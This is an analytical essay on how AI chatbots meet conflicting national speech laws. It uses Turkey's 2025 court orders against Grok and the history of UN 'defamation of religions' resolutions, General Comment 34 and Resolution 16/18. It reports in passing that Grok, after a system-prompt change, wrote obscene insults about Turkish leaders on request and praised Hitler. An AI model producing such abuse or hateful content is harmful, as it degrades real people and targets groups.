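# Whose speech norms should globally deployed AI models follow when national laws conflict?

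## What happens when speech is legal in one country and a crime in another

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok usually use a single model to answer people in many countries, but speech laws are national. A crude joke about a president is ordinary political speech in the United States but can carry a prison term in Turkey. Holocaust denial is legal in the United States but a crime in Germany. The developer has to decide which of these rules the model's answers will follow. An early test came on 9 July 2025, when a court in Ankara ordered a block on text that Grok had written.

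### The order against Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok and has built it into his social network, X. Users who mention @grok in a post get a public reply. On 6 July 2025 xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. The new instructions reportedly allowed politically incorrect statements as long as some argument supported them, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*.

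Turkish users began asking Grok for profanity about politicians and celebrities, and it complied. Bianet's *Turkish prosecutors investigate X's Grok AI after offensive content targeting Erdoğan, Atatürk* describes vulgar abuse of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, some of which also targeted their mothers and wives. In their statement, prosecutors also mentioned offensive remarks about the Prophet Muhammad.

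The Ankara chief prosecutor opened an investigation into three suspected offences: insulting Atatürk's memory, defaming the president and publicly denigrating religious values (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content*). Law No. 5816 protects Atatürk, and Article 299 of the Penal Code protects the president (Modern Diplomacy, *Turkey Launches World's First Legal Probe into Elon Musk's Grok AI Chatbot*, 2025). Article 216 of the same code covers religious belief.

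The 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Ankara granted the prosecutor's request, Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* reports. According to Korkut's *From exception to rule*, these judgeships mostly rule on the case file without hearing the publisher, and appeals go to another judgeship of the same kind. The order cited national security and public order, which are grounds for blocking under Turkey's internet law, and convicted nobody of insult. That law also lists insult to Atatürk by name as a ground, as OSW's *Discipline and punish* (2025) notes, but the court used the broader grounds. A complaint under the criminal code therefore led to a block under the internet law. Yurtsever (2025) points out in *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* that a block works against a foreign company even when it has no developer in the country and no local assets to seize.

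Early reports disagreed about how much the court had blocked. Bianet reported a nationwide ban on the chatbot that day, and NDTV's *X's Grog Chatbot Blocked In Turkey After Responses Insulted Erdogan* (2025) also reported that all of Grok was blocked. The prosecutor's statement, which Bianet quoted, mentions an "access ban" but does not specify what was banned. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*, however, reported a block on only "some content". It cited the transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, as saying that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would if necessary. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, put the number of blocked posts at about 50.

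The 50-post version is right, or at least the only one that took effect. However, in September Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* described the 50-post ruling and a July ban on Grok as two separate orders, and said the authorities never implemented the ban. A second order is hard to reconcile with the minister's statement. It also doesn't fit Akdeniz's chronology, reported by Nazli (2025) in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, in which Turkey blocked individual posts in July and the whole account in September.

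X deleted some of the posts and hid others only from users in Turkey, a practice called geo-restriction. xAI reversed the prompt change and said it now blocked hate speech before Grok posted it. xAI's changes affected users everywhere, though the Turkish complaint was probably not the main reason for them, since Grok had also praised Hitler that week and called people with common Jewish surnames "future fascists".

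Turkey has also blocked Grok posts for reasons other than profanity. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* counts 12 such posts in four cases, which concerned allegations of favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, an irregular university appointment and fake diplomas. In the stock market case, an Istanbul court blocked Grok's output along with 177 news reports and social media posts about a deputy minister and his wife, according to the same organisation's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. The earliest of the four cases dates from February 2025, which undercuts the common claim that the July order was the first against an AI chatbot, though it was the first over insults and the first to draw international attention. In September 2025 a court ordered a block on the entire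 @grok account, but X had still not enforced it by August 2026, according to *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*.

### Three kinds of national speech law

Restrictive jurisdictions, such as Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising authority or religion, while permissive ones either have no such laws or don't enforce them. But almost every country forbids some speech that another allows, and these bans fall into recognisable types.

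Blasphemy laws punish insults to a religion, its figures or its symbols. Article 216(3) of the Turkish penal code is fairly mild. As translated by the campaign End Blasphemy Laws, it sets six months to a year in prison for openly disrespecting a group's religious belief, if the act could endanger public peace. The pianist Fazıl Say faced charges in 2013 of insulting Islamic values in Twitter messages.

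Lèse-majesté laws punish insults to a monarch, and Thailand's carries three to fifteen years in prison. Some republics have similar laws, including Article 299 of Turkey's penal code. The English text published by the Venice Commission (2016), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, sets a prison term of one to four years for insulting the president, increased by a sixth if the insult was public. Prosecution requires the justice minister's permission, so a member of the government decides which insults reach a court. Cyprus Mail's *Top European court says Turkey should change law on insulting president* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of people have faced prosecution under Article 299.

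Democracies also ban some speech. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code provides up to five years in prison or a fine for publicly denying, approving or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb public peace. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the same statement. The German and Turkish provisions both require a risk to public peace, so a developer who wanted to honour one and ignore the other would need a standard beyond the wording of the laws.

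### The international standard

The usual candidate is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty of 1966 that Turkey, Germany, the United States and most other countries have joined. Article 19 protects everyone's freedom to look for, receive and share any kind of information or idea, "regardless of frontiers". It also lets states restrict that freedom, on conditions that lawyers summarise as a three-part test:

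1. The restriction must be *provided by law*. People must be able to know in advance what the rule forbids, and the rule must limit official discretion.
2. It must serve a *legitimate aim* from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
3. It must be *necessary and proportionate*. The state has to show a real threat and use the least intrusive measure that would deal with it.

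Most of the argument is about the third step. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case under Article 299. It applied the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty whose test has the same structure. Şorli had shared a caricature and a photograph of the president on Facebook, with satirical comments. Turkish courts held him in pre-trial detention and gave him a suspended sentence of eleven months and twenty days. The European court accepted that the restriction had a basis in law and that protecting reputation was a legitimate aim, but unanimously found the restriction disproportionate. It held that nothing in the case justified detention or a criminal sanction, even a suspended one, and that a special law giving a head of state more protection than other people was not in keeping with the Convention. It said that amending the law would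 be an appropriate remedy. Four years later, Article 299 was part of the case against Grok.

The Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Press Release concerning the Decision on Insult against the President*, however, argues that an insult to the president also attacks the values and functions the office represents, which is why the code places the offence among those against state sovereignty rather than personal dignity. This reasoning explains why there is a separate offence, but does much less to explain why it needs a prison sentence. The European judges started from the same premise and concluded nearly the opposite, that state institutions must show restraint because of their dominant position.

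The order against Grok that blocks 50 identified posts, many of them obscene abuse of someone's relatives, is about as narrow as blocking gets. The September order against the whole account is much harder to defend because it would also take down lawful answers. Korkut cites two earlier European judgments, from 2012 and 2015, against Turkish blocks on entire platforms over single items. Both orders against Grok may fail at the first step anyway, because Turkey's Constitutional Court found in 2023 that Article 8/A of the internet law, which allows fast blocking on security and public order grounds, lacked basic safeguards against arbitrary use.

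Article 20(2) of the ICCPR, by contrast, requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The duty concerns harm to people. An obscenity about Atatürk or a prophet does not by itself urge anyone to act against other people, so Article 20(2) does not require a ban on it. Whether hurting believers' feelings should also count as harm was the central question in a United Nations dispute from 1999 to 2010. Grok's remarks about Jewish surnames come closer to incitement than anything in the descriptions of its Turkish posts.

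The covenant is an incomplete basis for a model's speech rules. The United States, home to most of the large Western developers, joined with a reservation that Article 20 would not require it to restrict constitutionally protected speech. The covenant's treatment of Holocaust denial is also unsettled. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, upheld a French conviction for denial in 1996, but said in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant. The treaty binds states, not companies, so a company that adopts the three-part test does so by choice.

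Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025) reports that on the day of the Turkish order, Poland announced it would report Grok to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians, and that its digitisation minister said freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". He may well be correct about AI models, but Article 19 also covers seeking and receiving information, so it protects the people who ask them questions.

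### How a model differs from a social network

Governments and platforms have worked out routines for speech that crosses borders. A court lists certain web addresses and the platform hides them in the court's country, but this approach is poorly suited to AI models.

The most obvious difference between social networks and AI models is authorship. A social network only carries offending posts that other people wrote, but a model's developer has no such third party to point to because its own product composed the words. Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content* reports that X's Turkish lawyer, Gönenç Gürkaynak, said he had never imagined Grok might face criminal prosecution and have to defend itself. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be prosecuted, and any liability must fall on someone else.

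The user could be held responsible, since a model writes on request and Grok produced its Turkish insults because people asked for them. But Uraloğlu told reporters that software acts within the permissions its makers give it, and that it was unacceptable for it to insult people "upon request". Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* dates a Turkish bill on the subject to 7 November 2025. Yurtsever reads the bill as making the person who directs the system the primary offender, with aggravated liability for developers whose design or training enabled the offence. The bill would also make developers and content providers jointly responsible for taking down unlawful output within six hours, according to Mondaq's *Amendment Proposal Regarding AI Systems in Türkiye*.

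Takedown assumes that there is something to take down. Grok was an unusual case, a model that published its answers as posts with addresses, and so a court could list 50 of them. Most chatbot answers appear in a private window and have no public address. Even the September order against the @grok account would not have touched the version of the chatbot inside X, as Bianet noted. A government that objects to private answers can block the service, or it can press the developer to change what the model will say. (Such a change could go into the training, the instructions or a filter, which matters a good deal for who else feels it.)

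Changing a model this way also restricts more speech than blocking a post, because a block removes one text while a rule in the model applies to every future answer on the subject. Faruk Çayır, a lawyer quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, calls this preventive censorship. One advantage of a model, though, is that it can leave out the obscenity and still answer a question about the president's record, while a platform must either show or hide the whole post.

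Outsiders can detect blocked social media accounts more easily than refusals by AI models. When X withholds an account in Turkey, people abroad can still see it, its owner can notice, and monitors can count it. Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) reports such a count, though Korkut complains that platforms do not show account holders the orders against them. A model's refusal, whether open or evasive, is visible only to the user who asked, because it removes no one's published work. Outsiders can detect a pattern only by asking the model the same questions from different countries and in different languages, then comparing the answers.

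### The choices open to a developer

A developer facing conflicting laws has three basic options.

A company can keep one rule everywhere. xAI's promise to stop hate speech before Grok posts, for example, made no distinction between countries. If the rule is permissive, the model will break the law in restrictive jurisdictions and the developer risks a block. A rule strict enough to satisfy every government would apply Turkey's insult laws to a user in Texas. A company can also keep its own rule by not carrying out an order, as X has done with the September 2025 ruling. Turkey's courts continued to block individual Grok posts instead.

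The second option is to adjust by region, which is what X usually does with posts. In August 2026 a Turkish court ordered it to restrict the presidential campaign account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul. X complied and challenged the order in court (Stanciuc, 2026, *X is fighting a Turkish order to block Ekrem Imamoglu's campaign account*). Complying first and litigating afterwards keeps the service running, but the restriction remains in force during the case. X had blocked İmamoğlu's account in May 2025 and promised to appeal. Al-Monitor reported that users in Turkey still could not open it two months later.

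A developer can also leave the market. The music service Spotify said in July 2025 that it was considering this in Turkey, after a minister accused it of insulting national and religious values through playlists that users had made, Global Voices reports. Leaving spares the company from enforcing a law it objects to, but its users lose the whole service, including the great majority of uses that offend nobody. Nazli notes that virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, are widely used in Turkey, so some people would keep using a model after its developer had officially left.

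## The UN campaign against defamation of religions, 1999 to 2010

Governments argued over a single worldwide rule for speech about religion long before AI developers faced the question. From 1999 to 2010, a bloc of mostly Muslim-majority states campaigned at the United Nations for states to protect religions themselves from insult and contempt, which the bloc called "defamation of religions". *Defaming the freedom of religion or belief* (Van Schaik, 2022) lists 17 resolutions on the subject. None was binding, but the sponsors hoped to turn the idea into international law, and opponents feared a worldwide blasphemy law.

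The Commission on Human Rights, a body of 53 states, passed the first resolutions. The 47-member Human Rights Council replaced it in 2006. From 2005 the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, also passed resolutions.

### From "Defamation of Islam" to "Defamation of religions"

In April 1999 Pakistan proposed a resolution called "Defamation of Islam" to the Commission on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a 57-member bloc then called the Organisation of the Islamic Conference. According to the meeting records that van Schaik quotes, Pakistan's delegate complained that some countries and media portrayed Islam as hostile to human rights and associated it with terrorism. People spoke of an "Islamic bomb", he said, but nobody would attach the name of another religion to a weapon.

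Germany, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft mentioned only one religion and proposed widening the text and title to cover all religions. Pakistan replied that this would defeat the draft's purpose of drawing attention to a problem specific to Islam. The two sides reached a compromise the next day, and the Commission adopted "Defamation of religions" without a vote.

The compromise settled very little. The phrase "defamation of religions" appeared only in the title, nobody defined it, and Germany stated that it attached no legal meaning to the word "defamation". Van Schaik's criticism that the EU was too accommodating seems fair in hindsight. By asking only for equal treatment of religions, the EU did not challenge the idea that a religion can be a victim, and it gave the OIC a title that sounded universal.

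The UN Commission on Human Rights adopted a similar text without a vote in 2000, although Portugal, for the EU, said the subject did not belong there. In 2001 the EU asked for a vote and lost by 28 to 15, with 9 abstentions. The Commission's resolution, *Combating defamation of religions as a means to promote human rights* (2001), asserted that defamation of religions "leads to violations of the human rights of their adherents". Most of the later argument was about whether this is true, and whether it would justify restricting speech. In 2002 the Commission also called for respect for religions' "value systems".

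Van Schaik, partly following the legal scholar Lorenz Langer, finds several motives for the campaign, including concern about Islam's image abroad and opposition to Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*. The OIC had called for a worldwide ban on the book in 1989, and in 1991 it asked its secretary-general to start work on an international convention to protect sacred values. OIC governments also resented criticism from UN experts, who had reported in 1994 on Saudi punishments for comments on religion and in 1996 on Pakistan's blasphemy laws. Saudi Arabia treated the 1994 report as an attack on Islam. A resolution against defaming Islam could therefore protect governments from criticism as well as believers from hostility, though the sponsors' self-interest does not by itself make their arguments wrong.

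### The votes

The Commission passed a resolution every year until 2005, with 29 to 32 votes in favour and 14 to 16 against from 2002 onwards. In September 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad, and that autumn Yemen, acting for the OIC, took the issue to the General Assembly. There, 101 states voted for *Combating defamation of religions* (2005). Protests over the cartoons turned deadly in early 2006, and support rose to 111 votes that December. A United Nations press release presented the 2006 resolution as a response to the cartoons.

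The table shows final votes. The figures come from UN records, except the General Assembly figures for 2008 and 2009, which come from Middle East Forum's *U.N. assembly again votes against defaming religion* and Human Rights Voices' *Vote on Combating Defamation of Religions*.

| Body and date | For | Against | Abstaining | Yes share of yes and no votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, April 2001 | 28 | 15 | 9 | 65% |
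| Assembly, December 2005 | 101 | 53 | 20 | 66% |
| Assembly, December 2006 | 111 | 54 | 18 | 67% |
| Assembly, December 2007 | 108 | 51 | 25 | 68% |
| Council, March 2008 | 21 | 10 | 14 | 68% |
| Assembly, December 2008 | 86 | 53 | 42 | 62% |
| Council, March 2009 | 23 | 11 | 13 | 68% |
| Assembly, December 2009 | 80 | 61 | 42 | 57% |
| Council, March 2010 | 20 | 17 | 8 | 54% |
| Assembly, December 2010 | 79 | 67 | 40 | 54% |

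In 2006, 111 of the 165 states that voted yes or no in the Assembly supported the resolution, or 67%. In 2010 it was 79 of 146, or 54%. Abstentions more than doubled over the same four years, so supporters fell from 58% of all UN members to 41%. (Other accounts sometimes give different totals because the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, votes a few weeks before the full Assembly. Van Schaik's 76 to 64 for 2010 is the committee's count.)

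Support in the Council held up longer and even rose in 2009, when Bolivia and Gabon moved from abstaining to voting yes, as FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council, resolution on defamation of religions* noted with regret. A year later the resolution passed by three votes and would have failed if two supporters had voted no.

### The OIC's case

Muslims did face the discrimination that the OIC complained about. In *Combating defamation of religions* (2008), the UN Human Rights Council expressed concern about the profiling of Muslim minorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, laws designed to monitor those minorities, and physical attacks on places of worship. In 2010 the Council condemned bans on building minarets, a few months after Swiss voters had approved one. Opponents mostly accepted this part of the OIC's argument. According to the meeting summary by UN Geneva (2010), the United States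 shared the concern about discrimination, and Brazil regretted increasing violence against Muslims.

But profiling and minaret bans are government actions, so states could oppose them without restricting anyone's speech. To justify restrictions, the OIC argued that contempt for a faith leads to violence against its followers. Zamir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wrote in October 2009 that distorting or ridiculing a religion could dehumanise its followers and help others justify violence against them. Earlier that year, his delegation had pointed to Nazi propaganda against the Jews before the Holocaust.

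This is the OIC's best argument. A ban on incitement applies only once somebody advocates hatred in a way that urges harm, and by then years of stereotyping may have made an audience willing to listen. If persecution usually starts this way, a state that waits for incitement acts too late. But most mockery of religion leads to no violence, and the OIC's argument includes no way to tell in advance which mockery will. The Nazi example also fits poorly, because Nazi propaganda attacked Jews as people far more than it ridiculed their religious beliefs.

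Akram's letter also mentioned ridicule that aims to provoke believers themselves into violence. This is a much weaker reason for a ban, because a cartoon's legality would then depend on how the people it offended reacted, and the groups that reacted most violently would get the most protection.

Supporters also argued that protecting a religion is part of protecting its followers' freedom. In 2008 the Council's majority stated that protecting religions from contempt was an essential element in everyone's exercise of freedom of thought, conscience and religion. In 2010 the Saudi delegate described respect for religious symbols as part of believers' rights. Constant public contempt for a religion could plausibly make its followers afraid to dress or worship as it requires. But the freedom at risk belongs to the believers, and a state can protect it by punishing threats, harassment and discrimination.

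The sponsors denied wanting to restrict free expression, and Akram told the Council in 2010 that the text was not meant to limit it. But according to van Schaik, the Assembly's 2006 resolution had named "respect for religions and beliefs" as a ground for restricting expression. The ICCPR's closed list of legitimate aims does not include that ground. The Council's 2008 resolution repeated the covenant's list, so the sponsors had retreated on this point, though they still asked for protection from contempt.

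### The opponents' reply

Western states and their allies answered that human rights belong to people, not to religions. Chile's ambassador, Carlos Portales, told the Council in 2010 that its concern was people and the protection of their rights, not religion as such. France, speaking for the EU, said that international law protects individuals' freedom of religion or belief but was not designed to protect belief systems. Article 20 of the ICCPR already requires states to prohibit a preacher's call for attacks on a mosque, because it incites violence against people. Calling Muhammad a false prophet contradicts a belief but doesn't threaten anyone.

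Many cases are harder to classify. One of the Danish cartoons showed Muhammad with a bomb in his turban, and people still disagree about whether it criticised violence in the name of Islam or accused Muslims in general of terrorism. The distinction between beliefs and people doesn't settle this, but a court applying it can look at what the cartoon advocates doing to Muslims.

The opponents also pointed out that nobody had defined the offence. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights reported in September 2008 that countries had different ideas of what defamation of religion meant. Ordinary defamation law usually protects an identifiable person's reputation against false statements of fact, but a court cannot use evidence to decide whether Muhammad was the last prophet. Religions also contradict each other. Van Schaik observes that the Muslim belief in Muhammad as the final prophet denies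 the faith of the Baha'i, who recognise later prophets, and that calling Christ the son of God is blasphemous from a Jewish perspective. A law that protected every religion from contradiction would therefore ban the central teachings of several of them. In practice, the authorities would have to decide whose doctrine to protect, and they would usually choose the majority's.

Critics feared that governments would use the resolutions to justify prosecutions at home. CIHRS, a Cairo human rights institute, said in 2009 that authoritarian governments commonly used the concept of defamation of religions to violate civil liberties and discriminate against minorities. The US ambassador, Eileen Donahoe, predicted in the 2010 debate that governments would abuse people's rights in the Council's name. Human Rights First, an American organisation, said the concept often helped justify abusive national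 blasphemy laws.

The critics are more confident about this than their evidence warrants. In its statement, CIHRS names no prosecution that relied on a UN resolution, and a UN expert was already criticizing Pakistan's blasphemy laws three years before the first resolution. The resolutions can't have caused laws that already existed, but a government could cite the resolutions when foreigners objected to those laws. In a report on Islamophobia covering 2009 and 2010, which van Schaik quotes, the OIC did argue that the series of UN votes had made defamation of religions "a standalone concept with international legitimacy". Van Schaik rejects the claim because repeatedly passing a non-binding text doesn't turn it into law.

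### Two universal rules

Some history supports reading the dispute as a conflict between universal rights and countries that wanted an exception for their own culture. The OIC's 1990 Cairo Declaration made all human rights subject to Islamic law, and van Schaik treats the defamation campaign as part of the same resistance to universal standards.

The OIC was asking the UN for a universal rule rather than an exception. In his letter of October 2009, Akram wrote that all religions "merit equal respect and protection" and called for "a single universal international human rights framework". *Combating defamation of religions*, the UN Human Rights Council's 2009 resolution, began by reaffirming that all human rights are universal. Western governments also said they were defending universal rights. The two sides disagreed about whether the rule for every country should protect religions from insult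 or protect the right to criticise them.

The OIC meant its rule to be enforceable. Akram addressed his letter to a UN committee that was considering additions to the international convention against racism. The UN Human Rights Council's *Outcome referred to in paragraph 2 (d) of the road map* (2009) compiles the proposals that states sent to this committee. Some states wanted to make it a crime to publish material that insults what the followers of any religion regard as sacred. Others said that states had to stop the publication of "blasphemous caricatures". If Denmark had joined such a treaty, it would probably have had to prosecute *Jyllands-Posten*.

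The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2009) reported that Pakistan's submission copied the exact language of an Irish law on blasphemous libel passed that July. Ireland's justice minister had assured critics that the law would make prosecution almost impossible. Sweden, on behalf of the EU, opposed Pakistan's submission even though its wording came from an EU member's law. This gave some substance to the OIC's complaint about double standards, although Ireland could just as well resolve the inconsistency by repealing its law, and ARTICLE 19 asked Ireland to amend it.

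The attempt at a treaty stalled. In March 2010 the Council adopted a text on the committee's work, but the text did not authorise the committee to write defamation of religions into a binding protocol, according to Human Rights First's *Tide Turning on "Defamations of Religions"*.

A call for universal standards can therefore support either policy. An AI developer that applies one rule everywhere still has to decide whether insulting a religion should count as harm, and it needs reasons beyond wanting to treat every country alike.

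### Why support fell

The UN's own experts undermined the concept. In 2006 the Council asked two special rapporteurs, independent experts who report to it on a particular subject, to examine defamation of religions. Asma Jahangir, who covered freedom of religion, and Doudou Diène, who covered racism, concluded that freedom of religion does not include a right to have a religion that is "free from criticism or ridicule". But they also warned states against rigidly defending free speech with no regard for religious feelings.

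Diène had earlier been sympathetic to the OIC's position. But in a report that his successor, Githu Muigai, presented in September 2008, Diène urged states to replace defamation of religions with the legal concept of incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. Muigai repeated the recommendation in July 2009, calling defamation of religions a sociological concept and incitement a legal norm. This gave governments a way to take anti-Muslim hatred seriously without voting for the OIC's text. The EU and Brazil cited the experts' position in the Third Committee's 2010 debate, according to ISHR's *Support for 'defamation of religion' continues to decline*.

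Non-governmental organisations also lobbied hard. In March 2009, more than 200 of them, including Muslim, Christian, Jewish and atheist groups, signed a petition against that year's Council resolution. In October, ARTICLE 19 and 26 other organisations published an open letter against the treaty proposals. Campaigners handed out more than 100 copies of a critical report during the Council's March 2010 session (Humanists International, *Gap closing on "Defamation of Religion"*, 2010).

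The effects of these efforts are hard to separate, but the timing helps a little. The Assembly's largest drop, from 108 votes to 86, came in December 2008, three months after Diène's report and before the big petition. Days after the petition, the OIC won the Council vote by a slightly larger margin than the year before. So the petition probably mattered less than its organisers hoped, at least at first, and the experts' advice more likely explains the early losses. By late 2009 governments had also agreed on texts that left out defamation of religions. Human Rights House's *Reject resolutions threatening freedom of expression* names two of them, the outcome of a UN conference on racism in April and a Council resolution in October.

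Of the 108 states that voted for the UN General Assembly's *Combating defamation of religions* (2007), 31 did not vote for the UN General Assembly's *Combating defamation of religions* (2010). Eight of them voted no: the Bahamas, Barbados, Fiji, Saint Lucia, Timor-Leste, Uruguay, Vanuatu and Zambia. Twenty abstained, half of them in Africa, and three did not vote. Six states that had abstained in 2007 voted no in 2010: Argentina, Chile, Mexico, Panama, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands. Only Nigeria and Guinea-Bissau moved towards the OIC's position.

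Argentina, Chile and Mexico all voted yes in 2005, abstained in 2007 and voted no in 2010. In the Council's debate in March 2010, Chile complained that the wording was not legally specific enough and could hamper free expression. Mexico supported the aim but objected to the wording, which it said touched on political and social principles that had taken the country years to work out. Argentina wanted future texts to be compatible with existing human rights treaties. These governments accepted that religious intolerance was a problem but rejected the OIC's legal solution.

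Most of the states that stopped voting with the OIC abstained rather than voting no. They included Benin, Cameroon and Togo, OIC members that had been among the sponsors of the 2008 Council resolution. The United States told the Council in March 2010 that it had spent the past year trying to build common ground, but the roll calls don't show whether governments were persuaded or gave in to diplomatic pressure. Although the OIC lost much of its outside support, China, Russia and most OIC members voted yes throughout.

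The OIC tried to save the text in 2010 by replacing "defamation" with "vilification" in most places and adding references to hatred of Jews and Christians. ISHR called the changes cosmetic, because the draft still linked insults to religion with incitement to hatred and so implied that blasphemy could fall outside the protection of free expression. The OIC said it would pursue the issue "relentlessly", but in March 2011, facing a real possibility of defeat in the Council, it proposed Resolution 16/18 instead.

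## Resolution 16/18 and the move from protecting beliefs to protecting people

Resolution 16/18 ended more than a decade of UN votes on defamation of religions. The Human Rights Council adopted it without a vote on 24 March 2011. It protects people from discrimination and violence over their religion without shielding the religion itself from criticism. Governments have repeated its main wording every year since, although they still disagree about which speech they may punish.

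### What the resolution asks governments to do

The earlier resolutions aimed to combat "defamation of religions". *Resolution adopted by the United Nations Human Rights Council 16/18* (2011) instead aims to combat intolerance, discrimination and violence against "persons based on religion or belief", and does not contain the word "defamation".

In paragraph 3, the Council condemned advocacy of religious hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. This wording comes from Article 20(2) of the ICCPR, so the resolution added no new kind of forbidden speech. In paragraph 4, the Council recognised that open public debate, along with dialogue between faiths, can be "among the best protections against religious intolerance". The OIC's earlier texts had mostly treated hostile speech about religion as a cause of intolerance. Resolution 16/18 also treats speech as a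 remedy, since people can publicly answer a false claim about Muslims.

Paragraph 5 lists eight actions for governments, and only one involves criminal law. Paragraph 5(f) calls for measures "to criminalize incitement to imminent violence based on religion or belief". The other seven are to build networks between communities, set up a body to spot religious tensions early, train officials in outreach, encourage community leaders to discuss the causes of discrimination, speak out against intolerance, use education to counter negative stereotypes of people, and recognise the value of respectful debate.

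Urging an angry crowd to burn down the mosque across the street is incitement to imminent violence. Telling employers not to hire Muslims is incitement to discrimination, which the Council condemned in paragraph 3 but did not ask governments to make a crime. Writing that the Qur'an is a forgery is not incitement to violence or discrimination.

Blitt (2011), in *Defamation of Religion*, compares paragraph 5(f) to the American constitutional rule from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects advocacy unless it calls for imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. He reads the paragraph as ruling out criminal penalties for anything less. But the Council asked governments to criminalise incitement to imminent violence without telling them to criminalise only that, and Article 20(2) still requires them to prohibit, in some form, incitement to discrimination and hostility. Du Plessis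 (2012), in *Defamation of Religion*, makes the opposite mistake when she writes that 5(f) also calls for criminalising the denigration of persons. Denigration is addressed in 5(g), where the suggested remedies are education and awareness-building.

The remaining paragraphs mostly concern governments' own conduct. Officials should not discriminate, police should not use religion as a reason to question or search people, and states should protect places of worship from vandalism. These measures deal with much of the discrimination the OIC had complained about, without restricting speech.

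### How the two sides reached agreement

Pakistan, acting for the OIC, negotiated the text with the United States, Turkey and other states. The eight actions came from a speech OIC secretary-general Ekmeleddin İhsanoğlu gave to the Council in September 2010. Building the resolution around his list probably made it easier for the OIC to accept, because the OIC could present the outcome as its own initiative.

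The US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a government advisory body, instead attributed the OIC's change of course to the murders of two Pakistani officials who had opposed their country's blasphemy laws. The murders, in January and March 2011, may have added urgency, but İhsanoğlu gave his speech before either of them. The OIC had also been losing votes in the General Assembly since 2008, and the prospect of an outright defeat is a simpler explanation.

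The OIC gave up the term "defamation of religions", the yearly UN reports on the subject, and any claim in the text that a religion itself deserves legal protection. It also did not get the observatory that İhsanoğlu had requested again on 1 March, which would have monitored defamation of all religions from within the UN human rights office.

Western states stopped seeking an explicit rejection of "defamation of religions" and accepted an OIC text that criticised negative stereotyping and religious profiling, which the OIC had long complained about in Western countries. The call to criminalise incitement to imminent violence was a very small concession for the United States, whose constitution already allows such incitement to be punished.

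The two sides already disagreed about the deal's meaning before the Council adopted it. Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, told the meeting that the resolution did not replace the earlier ones on defamation, which "continue to remain valid". The Saudi ambassador agreed, and said the earlier text "criminalizes attack on religion". According to Blitt, the American ambassador did not contradict them, and Hungary, speaking for the EU, rejected Akram's remarks only insofar as he had aimed them at the EU.

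Blitt argues that the UN should have repudiated the concept of defamation of religions outright. The OIC would almost certainly have refused to sponsor such a text, but its opponents could have forced a vote on a new defamation resolution that March and perhaps defeated it. A defeat would have been a clearer rejection than silence. However, the Council's membership changes every year, so the OIC could have tried again with more votes, and nobody would have had a shared text to appeal to.

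### The Human Rights Committee on blasphemy laws

The Council had avoided the question of whether national blasphemy laws are legal. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, answered it four months later in General Comment 34, its interpretation of Article 19. The committee had spent two years on the document, its first general comment on these provisions since 1983, according to Religion Clause's *New Interpretation of Covenant on Civil and Political Rights Rejects Blasphemy Laws* (2011).

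Paragraph 48 of the official United Nations text states that bans on showing disrespect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, are incompatible with the covenant, except in the specific circumstances described in Article 20(2). Even then, a ban must pass the three-part test in Article 19 and may not favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers. Governments also may not use such bans to punish criticism of religious leaders or comments on doctrine.

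The exception is therefore very narrow. A government may not punish a man merely for mocking Catholic communion, but it may punish him if the mockery is part of a campaign to have Catholics driven out of town, because he is then inciting hostility against them. Turkey's blasphemy law, Article 216(3) of its penal code, appears to fail this standard. The law requires a risk to public peace, but that risk can come from offended believers even if the speaker has not advocated hatred of anyone.

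A general comment is authoritative but does not bind states, and not everybody accepts this one. Cox (2020), in *Justifying Blasphemy Laws*, questions the committee's position because the covenant allows restrictions that protect public morals. In a very religious country, most people may find public blasphemy as indecent as people elsewhere find public obscenity. The committee answers elsewhere in the comment that a restriction based on morals cannot rest on the principles of a single tradition.

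A law against insulting any religion at all might meet that condition, so the morals argument has some force against the unqualified wording of paragraph 48. It is much weaker as a defence of the laws governments actually enforce. Many of these protect some religions more than others, as a group of experts noted the following year in the Rabat Plan of Action.

### The Rabat test for incitement

Both Resolution 16/18 and General Comment 34 depend on the word "incitement", and neither defines it. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) held expert workshops on the problem in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011. The experts met for a final time in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012 and adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. Governments attended only as observers.

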